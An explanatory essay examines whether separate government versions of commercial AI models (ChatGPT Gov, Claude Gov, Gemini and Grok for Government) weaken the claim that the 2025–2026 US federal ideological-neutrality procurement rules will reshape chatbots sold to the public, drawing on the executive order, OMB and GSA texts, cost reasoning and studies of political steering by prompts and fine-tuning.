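# Do separate government AI models undercut the claim that federal bias rules will change the AI sold to the public?

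## What do the federal bias rules require, and of which model?

Since July 2025, US policy has been that federal agencies buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Critics' one-model argument is that the policy will also change the models sold to the public, because vendors will find it too costly to keep a separate model for the government. But OpenAI, Anthropic and other vendors already sell government versions of their products. How far those versions weaken the argument depends first on what the rules require.

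### What a vendor can change

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The vendor sets these weights in two stages. In pre-training, the first and larger stage, the model learns language and facts from an enormous body of text, along with whatever slant the text has. In post-training, the vendor trains it further on chosen examples and graded answers, which shapes how it answers, when it refuses and how it handles contested subjects.

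Two products can use the same model weights and still differ in many ways. Each can have its own system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, for instance to give several views on a disputed question. Each can also have its own filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. A vendor can run the model on servers approved for government use, which changes where the computing happens but not the answers. The contract can also add duties about data, notice and permitted use.

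A "government version" can therefore be anything from a model with its own training to the public model with different paperwork. Only a version that the vendor trained differently, giving it different weights, is a separate model. The distinction matters for the one-model argument because training, testing and maintaining a separate model takes much more work than writing a system prompt.

### Executive Order 14319

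The policy rests on Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order opens with three complaints about unnamed AI models. One changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures, another would not generate images celebrating the achievements of white people, and a third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House attributed such results to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Two of the three complaints concern images, but the order's binding rules cover only models that produce language.

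Under section 3, agency heads may buy only "those LLMs developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

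For that last exception, the White House instructed its budget office to let vendors meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A vendor that openly documents the value judgments behind its model can thus meet that requirement without retraining the model. Disclosure does not, however, satisfy the ban on manipulating responses or the truth-seeking requirement.

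The order also says new LLM contracts must require compliance with the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service.

The White House was more reserved about AI sold outside the government, writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ...". That is weaker than a promise not to regulate them, but nothing in the order makes sales to the government depend on a vendor's other products. Any change in the AI sold to the public would be a side effect of a rule about government purchases.

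### The budget office's memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to turn the order into guidance and took about three weeks longer. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), issued the guidance on 11 December as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum restates both principles without the words "such as DEI" and requires agencies to obtain enough information from a vendor to determine whether an LLM complies.

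Agencies must request four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards, which summarise training, known risks and test scores; user guides; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A large developer already has most of this for its commercial customers.

An agency that wants more assurance can request a second, longer set of disclosures, and these run through nearly every layer of the product:

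- what the developer did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy;
- system prompts, especially those that govern answers where information is incomplete or open to interpretation;
- the kinds of output that filters restrict;
- results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics;
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations;
- any prompts, filters or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that a reseller has added to someone else's model.

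The longer list also includes "customizable system instructions that are additive to a base model's system prompts", which is the closest the memorandum comes to describing a government version made by prompt alone. Vought classed such instructions as a governance tool, so an agency may count them in a product's favour, but he did not say whether they are enough by themselves. The requirements apply to any LLM an agency buys, however the agency plans to deploy or modify it, so an agency cannot skip the check because its own staff will add a corrective prompt later.

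*In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm article on Mondaq, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bars no particular model and only requires vendors to supply information. It also calls the guidance the federal government's most significant AI regulation so far, because such a large buyer can affect how companies develop their products. "Relatively limited" slightly understates the requirements. Agencies must judge compliance from the documents they collect, and they should mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. Full disclosure alone does not protect a vendor whose model gives biased answers.

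The memorandum's largest exclusion is for national security systems, a legally defined class that covers intelligence, military and classified work. Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to these systems "to the extent practicable" but did not require it, so a model sold only for such systems faces no binding duty under M-26-04. Models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence need only a due-diligence check, and the memorandum does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, while the executive order has no expiry date.

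### The GSA contract clause

Agencies buy much of their software through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body, so the wording of GSA's contracts determines much of what vendors sign. In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause, 552.239-7001, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Most of it dealt with protecting government data, but one paragraph required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that a system followed both Unbiased AI Principles.

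This draft was stricter than the order on the second principle, because it banned intentionally encoding ideological judgments and left out the order's exception for judgments the user can see. It also gave the government the right to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time with its own benchmarks. A separate provision prohibited the system from refusing government requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. For that provision, GSA added that the vendor need not retrain the model or alter its weights, but it gave no such assurance about bias.

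Under the March draft, the government would also own any modification that a contractor developed specifically for it under the contract, including fine-tuned models, and the contractor could not use the result for anyone else. A model customised this way could therefore never have become the public one. The term did not cover work a vendor did independently, so a company that retrained its general model at its own expense to win federal business could have sold that model to everybody.

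Industry objected, chiefly to the draft's breadth, and on 17 June GSA published a revision for comment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The revision made most of the terms easier for contractors. Bias was the one area in which it was stricter, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), because GSA had deleted "commercial efforts" and now required contractors simply to "ensure" compliance. GSA also removed the reference to DEI and, according to another law firm's alert, Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), replaced it with a list of methods by which a contractor might embed partisan judgments. These include "training data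 selection, fine-tuning" and system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user types.

The June draft also extended duties up the supply chain through four "flowdown" clauses, terms that a contractor must pass on to its suppliers, including the model's original developer (Holland & Knight, 2026). Contractors gained some protection, because the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

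GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, an article for the trade publication FedScoop. Many of the objections were about control. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's probabilistic system does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried that duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that companies in its members' position cannot in general "guarantee model neutrality". A platform company can write a system prompt and add filters to someone else's model, but it usually cannot retrain it. The coalition's members evidently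 did not think the layers they control would be enough to meet a duty to "ensure" neutrality. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, wanted the duty reduced to commercially reasonable efforts, with responsibility shared between developers and government customers.

GSA conceded most of these points in the autumn. It issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Such deviations last until GSA rescinds them or writes them into the regulation, according to Jeffrey Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (January 2026). Contracting officers could use the new clause at once and had to use it from 19 October. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, with a formal rule to follow, according to Wiley's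 *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from this version, as has the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. This version still requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions in a way that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty.

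| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Embedding ideological judgments | Banned, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Banned, with a list of methods | Ban removed |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
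| Contractor's decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The revision cut the contractor's duties more than the government's powers. The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define. Contractors must still report within seven days any change that materially increases biased output. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) notes that they must also, on request, supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles". In the same article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that had criticised the drafts, judged the shorter text less open to political use, but said an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement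 law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts but said GSA's options are limited while the executive order stands. Despite the cuts, agencies are still instructed to buy only models that follow the principles.

### Would a system prompt be enough?

All of these texts apply only to the model that an agency buys, so a company could sell a neutral model to the Treasury and an openly partisan one to the public without breaching any of them. If the two models share weights, a rule about training would affect both, along with any other product built on those weights, but a rule that the vendor can meet through the system prompt need not change the public model.

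Suppose a vendor has post-trained its public model to favour one side on affirmative action, and sells agencies the same weights with a system prompt that calls for both sides. It is unclear whether this complies with the executive order. The order defines an LLM as a trained model and requires that it be "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that training matters, and this vendor intentionally trained a judgment into the model. But the order prohibits encoding judgments into a model's *outputs*, and the outputs give both sides when the prompt is in place. The White House also instructed OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply. The better reading seems to be that the vendor complies, at least if the prompt works reliably and the vendor discloses what it did.

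M-26-04 is more favorable to the vendor. In it, Vought told agencies to look at how a vendor manages risk at the "model, system, and/or application level", and a system prompt plainly counts. An agency that requests only the minimum documents might never learn how the vendor handled affirmative action in post-training, while one that requests the longer set could find out and decline to buy. Two agencies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same product and both comply with the memorandum.

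GSA's June draft would have put the vendor at serious risk of noncompliance, because it listed fine-tuning among the forbidden methods and the model's built-in judgment would have appeared whenever the prompt failed. The October clause has no such list. It does join the verbs "design, train, and configure" with "and", so on a literal reading a vendor that only wrote a prompt would not comply. In practice, every serious developer already trains for accuracy and could argue that this training meets the "train" requirement and the government prompt meets the "configure" requirement. Wiley's account of the clause supports that argument. According to Wiley, the contractor must supply guidance and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed, which suggests that GSA expected compliance to depend partly on configuration.

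The rules are less clear about which version of the model officials would test. The March draft specified tests on the system as configured for government users, with any government prompt switched on. The testing right that Will quotes from the October clause refers only to assessments of "the LLM". The vendor in the example would probably pass a test of the product as sold, but officials who tested the same weights without the prompt would find the slant and could suspend use the same day.

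## Why do critics expect vendors to keep a single model?

Critics argued in the summer of 2025, before OMB or GSA had written any guidance, that vendors would keep a single model. The fullest version of the argument is Adi Robertson's *The White House orders tech companies to make AI bigoted again*, which The Verge published in July. Robertson granted that a vendor might build a special government version, perhaps by adding "some blunt behind-the-scenes prompts". But Robertson argued that making a model lean consistently in one direction takes a lot of time and money, especially when the target is as broad and changeable as the administration's idea of DEI. Nearly every large US maker of consumer chatbots had or wanted federal contracts, and there was no "hard wall" between the development of government, business and consumer models. Robertson concluded that the incentives overwhelmingly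 favoured changing the whole product line.

*How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, lists several ways a company could comply: filter out topics, instruct the model to take a position, have it treat certain documents as authoritative, or train it on slanted data. The Center expected the effects to reach the public, so that a college student using ChatGPT for an assignment on climate change would probably get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets when evaluating grant applications. The effects would reach the student only if the vendor changed something the two products share.

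The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that government contracts can push companies to add features or biases they otherwise would not, and that these "often roll down to the user". It gave no example of this. It also warned that the administration could use the rules to press directly for changes in public models.

Others expected vendors to split their products, or to change very little. According to Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025), a former senior AI official at a federal agency, who spoke anonymously, thought the order could lead to "different classes of models", one for agencies and one for everyone else. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called the order "pretty light touch" in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government*,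 because he read it as requiring developers only to disclose how they intentionally guide a model. He overstated how far disclosure goes, but he was right that the order leaves vendors a good deal of room. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told the same outlet that compliance would be "extremely difficult", since models reproduce the contradictions and biases of the text they learn from.

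OpenAI held that its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order. If so, it would need neither a separate government model nor changes to the public one. A later Washington Post analysis makes that doubtful. According to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of about 29 sensitive issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave the right-leaning view alone. These results come from a year after the order, so they also count against the idea that it quickly changed public models. They do not rule out a smaller shift, because there are no matching figures for older models and GSA's clause was not yet in force.

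### The vendor's choice

The two camps disagree mainly about costs, and none of these writers estimated any. Suppose a vendor's public model would not satisfy a federal buyer. The vendor can disclose how the model works and change nothing, build a government version, change the model for everyone, or give up federal sales. If it simply picks the cheapest course, the one-model argument needs four premises:

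- a separate version costs more than changing the public model;
- federal sales are worth more than the change would cost;
- public customers would tolerate the change;
- no cheaper way to comply exists.

The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, for a vendor that releases five models a year.

| Course | What the vendor pays or loses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose and change nothing | Staff time and documents | 1 |
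| Add a government system prompt | Writing the prompt and testing it at each release | 3 |
| Post-train a separate model | 10 for training and testing at each release | 50 |
| Change the public model | 2 of extra work at each release, plus 15 in lost public profit | 25 |
| Leave the federal market | Profit on federal sales | 60 |

If agencies accept disclosure, the vendor spends 1 and the public model stays the same. If they want different answers and a system prompt can produce them, the vendor spends 3 and the public model still doesn't change. The critics' prediction comes true only if officials reject both disclosure and a system prompt, so that the vendor has to retrain a model. Changing the public model is then the cheapest option at 25, compared with 50 for a separate model and 60 for leaving. It costs less because the vendor has to post-train and test the public model anyway.

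The number of releases matters a great deal here. Let *n* be the number of releases a year, *p* the cost of a separate model per release, *e* the extra work per release on the public model, and *L* the profit lost from public customers. A separate model is the cheaper of the two when

*L* > *n*(*p* − *e*).

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 5 × (10 − 2) = 40. A loss of 15 is well below that, so the vendor would keep one model. With one release a year, the right-hand side would be 8, and the vendor would keep two models. With five releases a year, it would also keep two if changing the public model cost it 45 in public profit. If federal sales earned it a profit of only 20, it would give up those sales.

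The formula also exposes a gap in Robertson's case. A vendor must pay to refine a model whether it keeps one or two, so the high cost of refinement favours a single model only through the extra cost of refining a second.

### How well do prompts work?

The cheapest way to separate a government model from the public one is to give it a different system prompt, and prompts can greatly change a model's political answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-item political quiz to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model took the quiz ten times without steering and ten times under each of twelve system prompts, which produced 63,700 answers. Each prompt used 70 to 250 words to describe a political persona, such as a revolutionary economic leftist. The prompt explained about 88% of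 the variance in economic positions and 93% in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

The team acknowledged that the high figures partly reflect the study's design, since they wrote the personas to span the political range. The low figure for models is more informative, because a model that held to its trained views would have stood out. The models refused only 1.19% of the time, even when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

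A government prompt has to produce balanced free-form answers to whatever agency staff ask. The study instead used a quiz that accepted only five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and all twelve personas pulled toward one side. So the study is good evidence that a short prompt can override a model's default leaning, but much weaker evidence that it can keep a model balanced.

A second experiment shows the limits of prompting. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scoring answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On economics questions, the unmodified model scored 0.54. A system prompt containing five right-leaning economics answers lowered the score to 0.32, about the same as the 0.31 produced by fine-tuning on 200 such answers. On criminal justice, which the examples did not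 cover, the fine-tuned model moved 0.31 to the right, while the prompted one moved 0.11 to the left. Telling the model to be a market-minded economist overshot on economics, at 0.19, and changed its tone more than its underlying views. A vendor relying on a prompt would therefore have to check its effect on each topic.

Filters are also cheap, but they are cruder. The Brennan Center pointed out that ChatGPT once refused prompts about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but answered when the user added his middle initial. A refusal is also unlikely to satisfy an agency that wants truthful answers about climate change.

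Activation steering falls between prompting and retraining. The developer adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, shifted political answers this way. A similar method reduced political bias in *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), but the researchers had to choose the layer and strength of the adjustment by hand, which makes the method harder to transfer to another model. A vendor might have to redo that work for every release. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that earlier attempts at political steering, by fine-tuning and by activation, had "mixed results".

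### What does retraining cost?

Fine-tuning produces a separate model, but the training can require very little data. Graham and colleagues used 50 to 200 examples per model. The fine-tuned models kept their general ability, with all but one scoring within a percentage point of the original on a standard mathematics test. The exception was trained on deliberately false food safety advice.

The political effects spread beyond the topics used in training. Models trained only on economics answers with a right-leaning or left-leaning slant shifted in the direction of that slant on education, the environment and cultural taste. When asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, and one trained on right-coded musical taste did so in 51%. The original model never did. Data that was not openly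 slanted also had an effect. Training on 50 workplace questions answered in the style of a human-resources consultant moved the model nearly as far left as the openly left-leaning economics set did.

The version the team trained on *balanced* economics answers is the most relevant to a vendor trying to comply with a neutrality rule. It also ended up somewhat to the right of the original. On a scale from 0 (extreme) to 1 (safe), its score fell from 0.86 to 0.71 on 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views. Even an honest attempt at balance can apparently have side effects that the vendor must find and repair.

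Other studies support the general point, though they disagree about how predictable the effects are. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, only on sports team preferences. Its answers to nine political questions also changed, and a few were "radical". *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changes a model's score on that common political quiz, but that the political content of the training data makes no consistent difference. That conflicts with the matched left and right shifts Graham and colleagues found. The quiz is a crude measure, which may explain part of the conflict. Either way, a vendor cannot assume that balanced data will produce a balanced model.

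Testing is therefore likely to cost more than training. Graham and colleagues trained their 22 GPT-4.1 versions on about 3.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The evaluation for their published results took 198.7 million, roughly 63 times as many, and the early versions and tests they discarded used more tokens than everything in the final results. A research project evaluates far more than a product team would for one narrow change, and a token of training costs more than a token of testing, so the ratio is not a good estimate for a commercial vendor. But a vendor with a separate government model would have to test it again at each release, in addition to testing the public model. This repeated testing is the strongest reason to expect *p* to be well above *e*.

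Vendors' post-training also uses more data than these experiments did, and different methods. In *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that controlling a model's many subtle answers is "a leading-edge technical problem", and that the behaviour often results from messy interactions between a few earlier decisions. This makes a second model expensive to control, but it also makes a vendor wary of changing a public model that works, because every customer would get the side effects.

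### Federal sales and public customers

It is fairly safe to assume that federal business is worth having. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) calls the government "tech's biggest buyer", although that covers all technology, not just language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The payments were not guaranteed, and the Brennan Center thought the agreements were valuable mainly as a route to larger contracts.

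According to the Center, the Defense Department is also the government's biggest spender on AI. The exemption for national security systems leaves much of the department's work outside the binding rules, but vendors cannot count on it to ignore the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders guidance supporting both principles.

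It is much less certain how public customers would react. Some might welcome a model that gives more than one side of an argument, and for them *L* would be negative, meaning the vendor would gain from the change. Others might see the change as giving in to the administration, and leave. Much depends on whether people notice. The Brennan Center worried that steered answers would look like plain facts, so users would never know a company had engineered them. If that is right, few customers would leave, so the vendor would have more reason to keep a single model, and critics would find that model more troubling.

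Customers also gain little by switching between the large American vendors if those vendors all want federal contracts and all change their public models.

### When do firms split a product?

Companies face the same choice in international trade. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of European Union rules to change products sold elsewhere, because companies find it easier to sell one compliant version everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected AI companies to keep one product when the regulated market is large relative to the rest, the rule is strict and well enforced, the compliant version does not put customers off, and a second version is costly to maintain.

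On that last condition, they drew a distinction that fits the federal rules well. A second version is cheap if the rule requires only a surface change, but expensive if it requires "early forking", where the company changes something basic early in development and must then maintain two systems in parallel. They therefore expected the European duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot to have little effect abroad, since a company can show the notice to Europeans alone. They thought general-purpose models might change worldwide if compliance meant altering the models themselves. A government system prompt is a surface change like the notice, while retraining a model is closer to early forking.

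Other parts of Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis favour the critics. When a market has few competitors, they can all adopt the same change without losing customers to one another, as Google and Facebook did when they applied a European code on hate speech worldwide. Applying different standards to different customers can also hurt a company's reputation, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI companies were especially exposed to this because their own employees protest. But the federal rules cover sales to a single buyer, while European law covers everyone who sells in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought rules were least likely to spread abroad through certain products, including various government applications, because those markets tend to be regional.

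In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the US to pass stricter AI laws than the EU. The administration has since diverged from the EU on political neutrality, through purchasing and without a new law. Their theory has also not been fully tested in Europe. The EU has adopted its AI Act, but much of its implementation was still in progress when *Brussels effect or experimentalism* appeared. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes new challenges to Europe's influence as the United States and China pursue models of their own.

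Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million to train, and noted that the computing used for leading models was doubling about every six months. Hardly any vendor would build a government version if it had to be trained from scratch. But a vendor can now make one by post-training a finished model, and the fine-tuning experiments show how little data it takes to shift a model politically. Keeping the second model reliable is still expensive.

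That cost is even lower when a vendor already makes separate versions. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that Chinese rules would spread through the market, because many companies already made products specifically for China. Similarly, a vendor that already trains a separate model for the government had paid for much of the split before the bias rules arrived.

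## Are the government products separate models?

Most of the AI that civilian agencies buy appears to be the public model running on servers approved for government use. The clearest exception is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for classified work. Vendors keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders have to infer whether two products share them, mainly from how the vendor describes each product and how soon government customers get new public models.

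A security approval does not show whether a government product's weights differ from those of the public model. Agencies generally buy cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Its "Moderate" and "High" levels reflect how sensitive the data on the service can be. As Anthropic explains to public-sector customers, FedRAMP certifies cloud services, while AI models are "software components" that run inside them. A vendor can therefore get a government product approved without changing the model.

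| Product | Main buyers | Known differences from the public version | Separate model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | Agencies with sensitive data | Agencies host it themselves | Not at launch; current model undisclosed |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, FedRAMP version | Civilian agencies | Hosting, fewer features | Almost certainly not |
| Claude for Government | Federal, state and local agencies | Hosting, fewer features | No |
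| Claude Gov | Classified users | Custom-built models that refuse less | Almost certainly |
| Gemini for Government | Federal agencies, including the Pentagon | Security, agents, contract terms | Probably not |
| Grok for Government | Federal agencies | Contract terms, support | Probably not |
| Custom models from OpenAI and xAI | Selected national security customers | Undisclosed | Probably, if delivered |

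### ChatGPT

ChatGPT Gov differs from ordinary ChatGPT in who runs the software. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), published six months before the executive order, describes a version that agencies can install in their own Microsoft Azure cloud. Felipe Millon, OpenAI's government sales lead, told reporters that the company would provide "container images", packaged software that the customer hosts. According to GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov*, this lets an agency rely on its existing security controls and approve the product faster. The model was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's public flagship, and OpenAI's normal usage policies applied.

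OpenAI still offered ChatGPT Gov in late November 2026 as a self-hosted option for sensitive work, but its government web page does not name the model the product now runs.

OpenAI's main federal offer is now ChatGPT Enterprise, the product it sells to private companies. OpenAI obtained FedRAMP Moderate authorization for it in April 2026 and gave agencies GPT-5.5, then its most powerful model. Federal customers got GPT-5.6 on 10 July, one day after the public, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The one-day gap alone does not prove that the weights are the same, because OpenAI could have prepared a government variant after selected partners began testing GPT-5.6 in late June. But the company uses the same model names for both groups and has described no such variant.

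The differences OpenAI describes are in features and hosting. OpenAI writes in its help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* that it aims to bring the federal products "as close to Commercial parity as possible". The federal web version supports only ordinary chat, and agencies that build their own software on the models must send requests to a dedicated government address.

The bias rules cover these models. A source told Nextgov/FCW that all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services can use several of the GPT-5.6 models, and the department has no general exemption from the bias memorandum.

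OpenAI may have built separate models for defence and intelligence customers. It advertises "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis", without explaining how they differ from the public ones. It also planned a "customized version" of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The customization could range from a new menu to new model weights.

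OpenAI has not disclosed whether it supplies the Department of War with the public weights or a specially trained version. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which covers classified systems, OpenAI ruled out "guardrails off" models and models without safety training. It also kept control of the "safety stack", the filters and other checks it runs around the model. These terms would allow it to supply either version.

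### Claude

Anthropic sells two products with confusingly similar names. One of them, Claude for Government, is an application for federal, state and local agencies that runs the public models. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the application "typically receives new Claude models shortly after their commercial release", and each agency's administrators choose which of them staff can use. Anthropic earlier told customers that it kept the application updated with its "latest commercial model releases".

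The application runs on FedRAMP High servers operated by Palantir. Anthropic built the desktop version on the same software its commercial customers use, according to its *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). Agencies cannot reach it through a web browser or a phone, but Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes "near-feature parity" with the company's commercial products.

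Anthropic could still have given Claude for Government its own system prompt, and its product descriptions do not cover this. The same is true of the other vendors' civilian products. An agency can find out by requesting the longer set of disclosures under M-26-04, which includes system prompts, but the public has no right to request them.

Claude Gov is a family of models for classified work. In Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the company called them a "custom set" that it had built from government customers' feedback and put through the same safety testing as its other models. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Anthropic listed four improvements:

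- the models "refuse less" when they handle classified information;
- they better understand intelligence and defence documents;
- they are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security;
- they interpret complex cybersecurity data better.

A system prompt or a looser filter could reduce refusals, but neither would do much to improve a model's command of a dialect, which depends on training. Anthropic also lists "Gov models" separately from ordinary Claude among the models available on Amazon's cloud. It has not published how it trained Claude Gov or said outright that the weights differ, but a separately trained model is by far the most likely explanation.

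The terms of use also differ. During its dispute with the government, Anthropic told a federal court that it had worked with the Pentagon to modify its usage restrictions for the department's missions (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). OpenAI has claimed that "other AI labs" reduced their safety guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. But OpenAI was competing for the same business and did not name the labs, so its claim adds little to what Anthropic disclosed about refusals.

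Anthropic has been willing to customise further. Under its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, it planned to develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", which would also be separate models.

Claude Gov is therefore good evidence that a vendor will build a separate model for a customer it values, but much weaker evidence of how vendors will respond to the bias rules. Agencies were already using it in early June 2025, about seven weeks before the executive order, and none of the four improvements concerns political neutrality. Its users also work mostly on national security systems, which the memorandum exempts from its binding duties. Anthropic had a commercial reason to train a second model because these users needed help with tasks that the public Claude did poorly, such as working with classified documents. A civilian agency that wants balanced answers on affirmative action, by contrast,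 may need only a different prompt.

Anthropic also can't sell Claude Gov to the Environmental Protection Agency as a ready-made compliant model, because it would first have to retrain the model for neutrality, test it on civilian work and move it to other servers. Anthropic's experience maintaining two lines of models should make a third cheaper, but the company has not disclosed what the second one costs.

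### Gemini and Grok

Google describes Gemini for Government as a package built from its commercial products. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) lists the company's accredited commercial cloud, its Gemini models, enterprise search, added security and ready-made agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. In GSA's (2025) announcement of the deal, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised agencies tools "powered by our latest models". Neither announcement mentions a Gemini model trained for the government, but Google has not said that the weights are identical to those of its public models. The Pentagon chose Gemini for Government as the first product on GenAI.mil, so at least some of the department's staff use what appears to be a public model.

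Agencies can make separate models themselves. Dahut says they can use Google's Vertex AI platform to "tune or ground" a model, which means training it further or tying its answers to chosen documents. If an agency tuned Gemini for neutrality, it would bear much of the cost that the one-model argument assigns to the vendor, and the public Gemini would stay the same. But the original model would still have to pass the agency's check under M-26-04.

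Grok for Government is the version of xAI's model that civilian agencies can buy. When xAI (2025) announced its government business, it offered Grok 4, then its latest public model, along with search and other tools it called "industry-leading commercial products". It listed "custom models for national security and critical science applications" separately, for specific customers only. This suggests that ordinary agencies use the same model weights as the public, but xAI does not state this.

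In December 2025, xAI promised the Pentagon a "family of government-optimized foundation models" for classified work. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses, so the phrase suggests separate weights. But in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), xAI wrote only that it "will make available" these models. It described the systems it was supplying to GenAI.mil as "specially designed" for military users, but also as "powered by the Grok family of models". The special design could therefore be tools and hosting around the public Grok.

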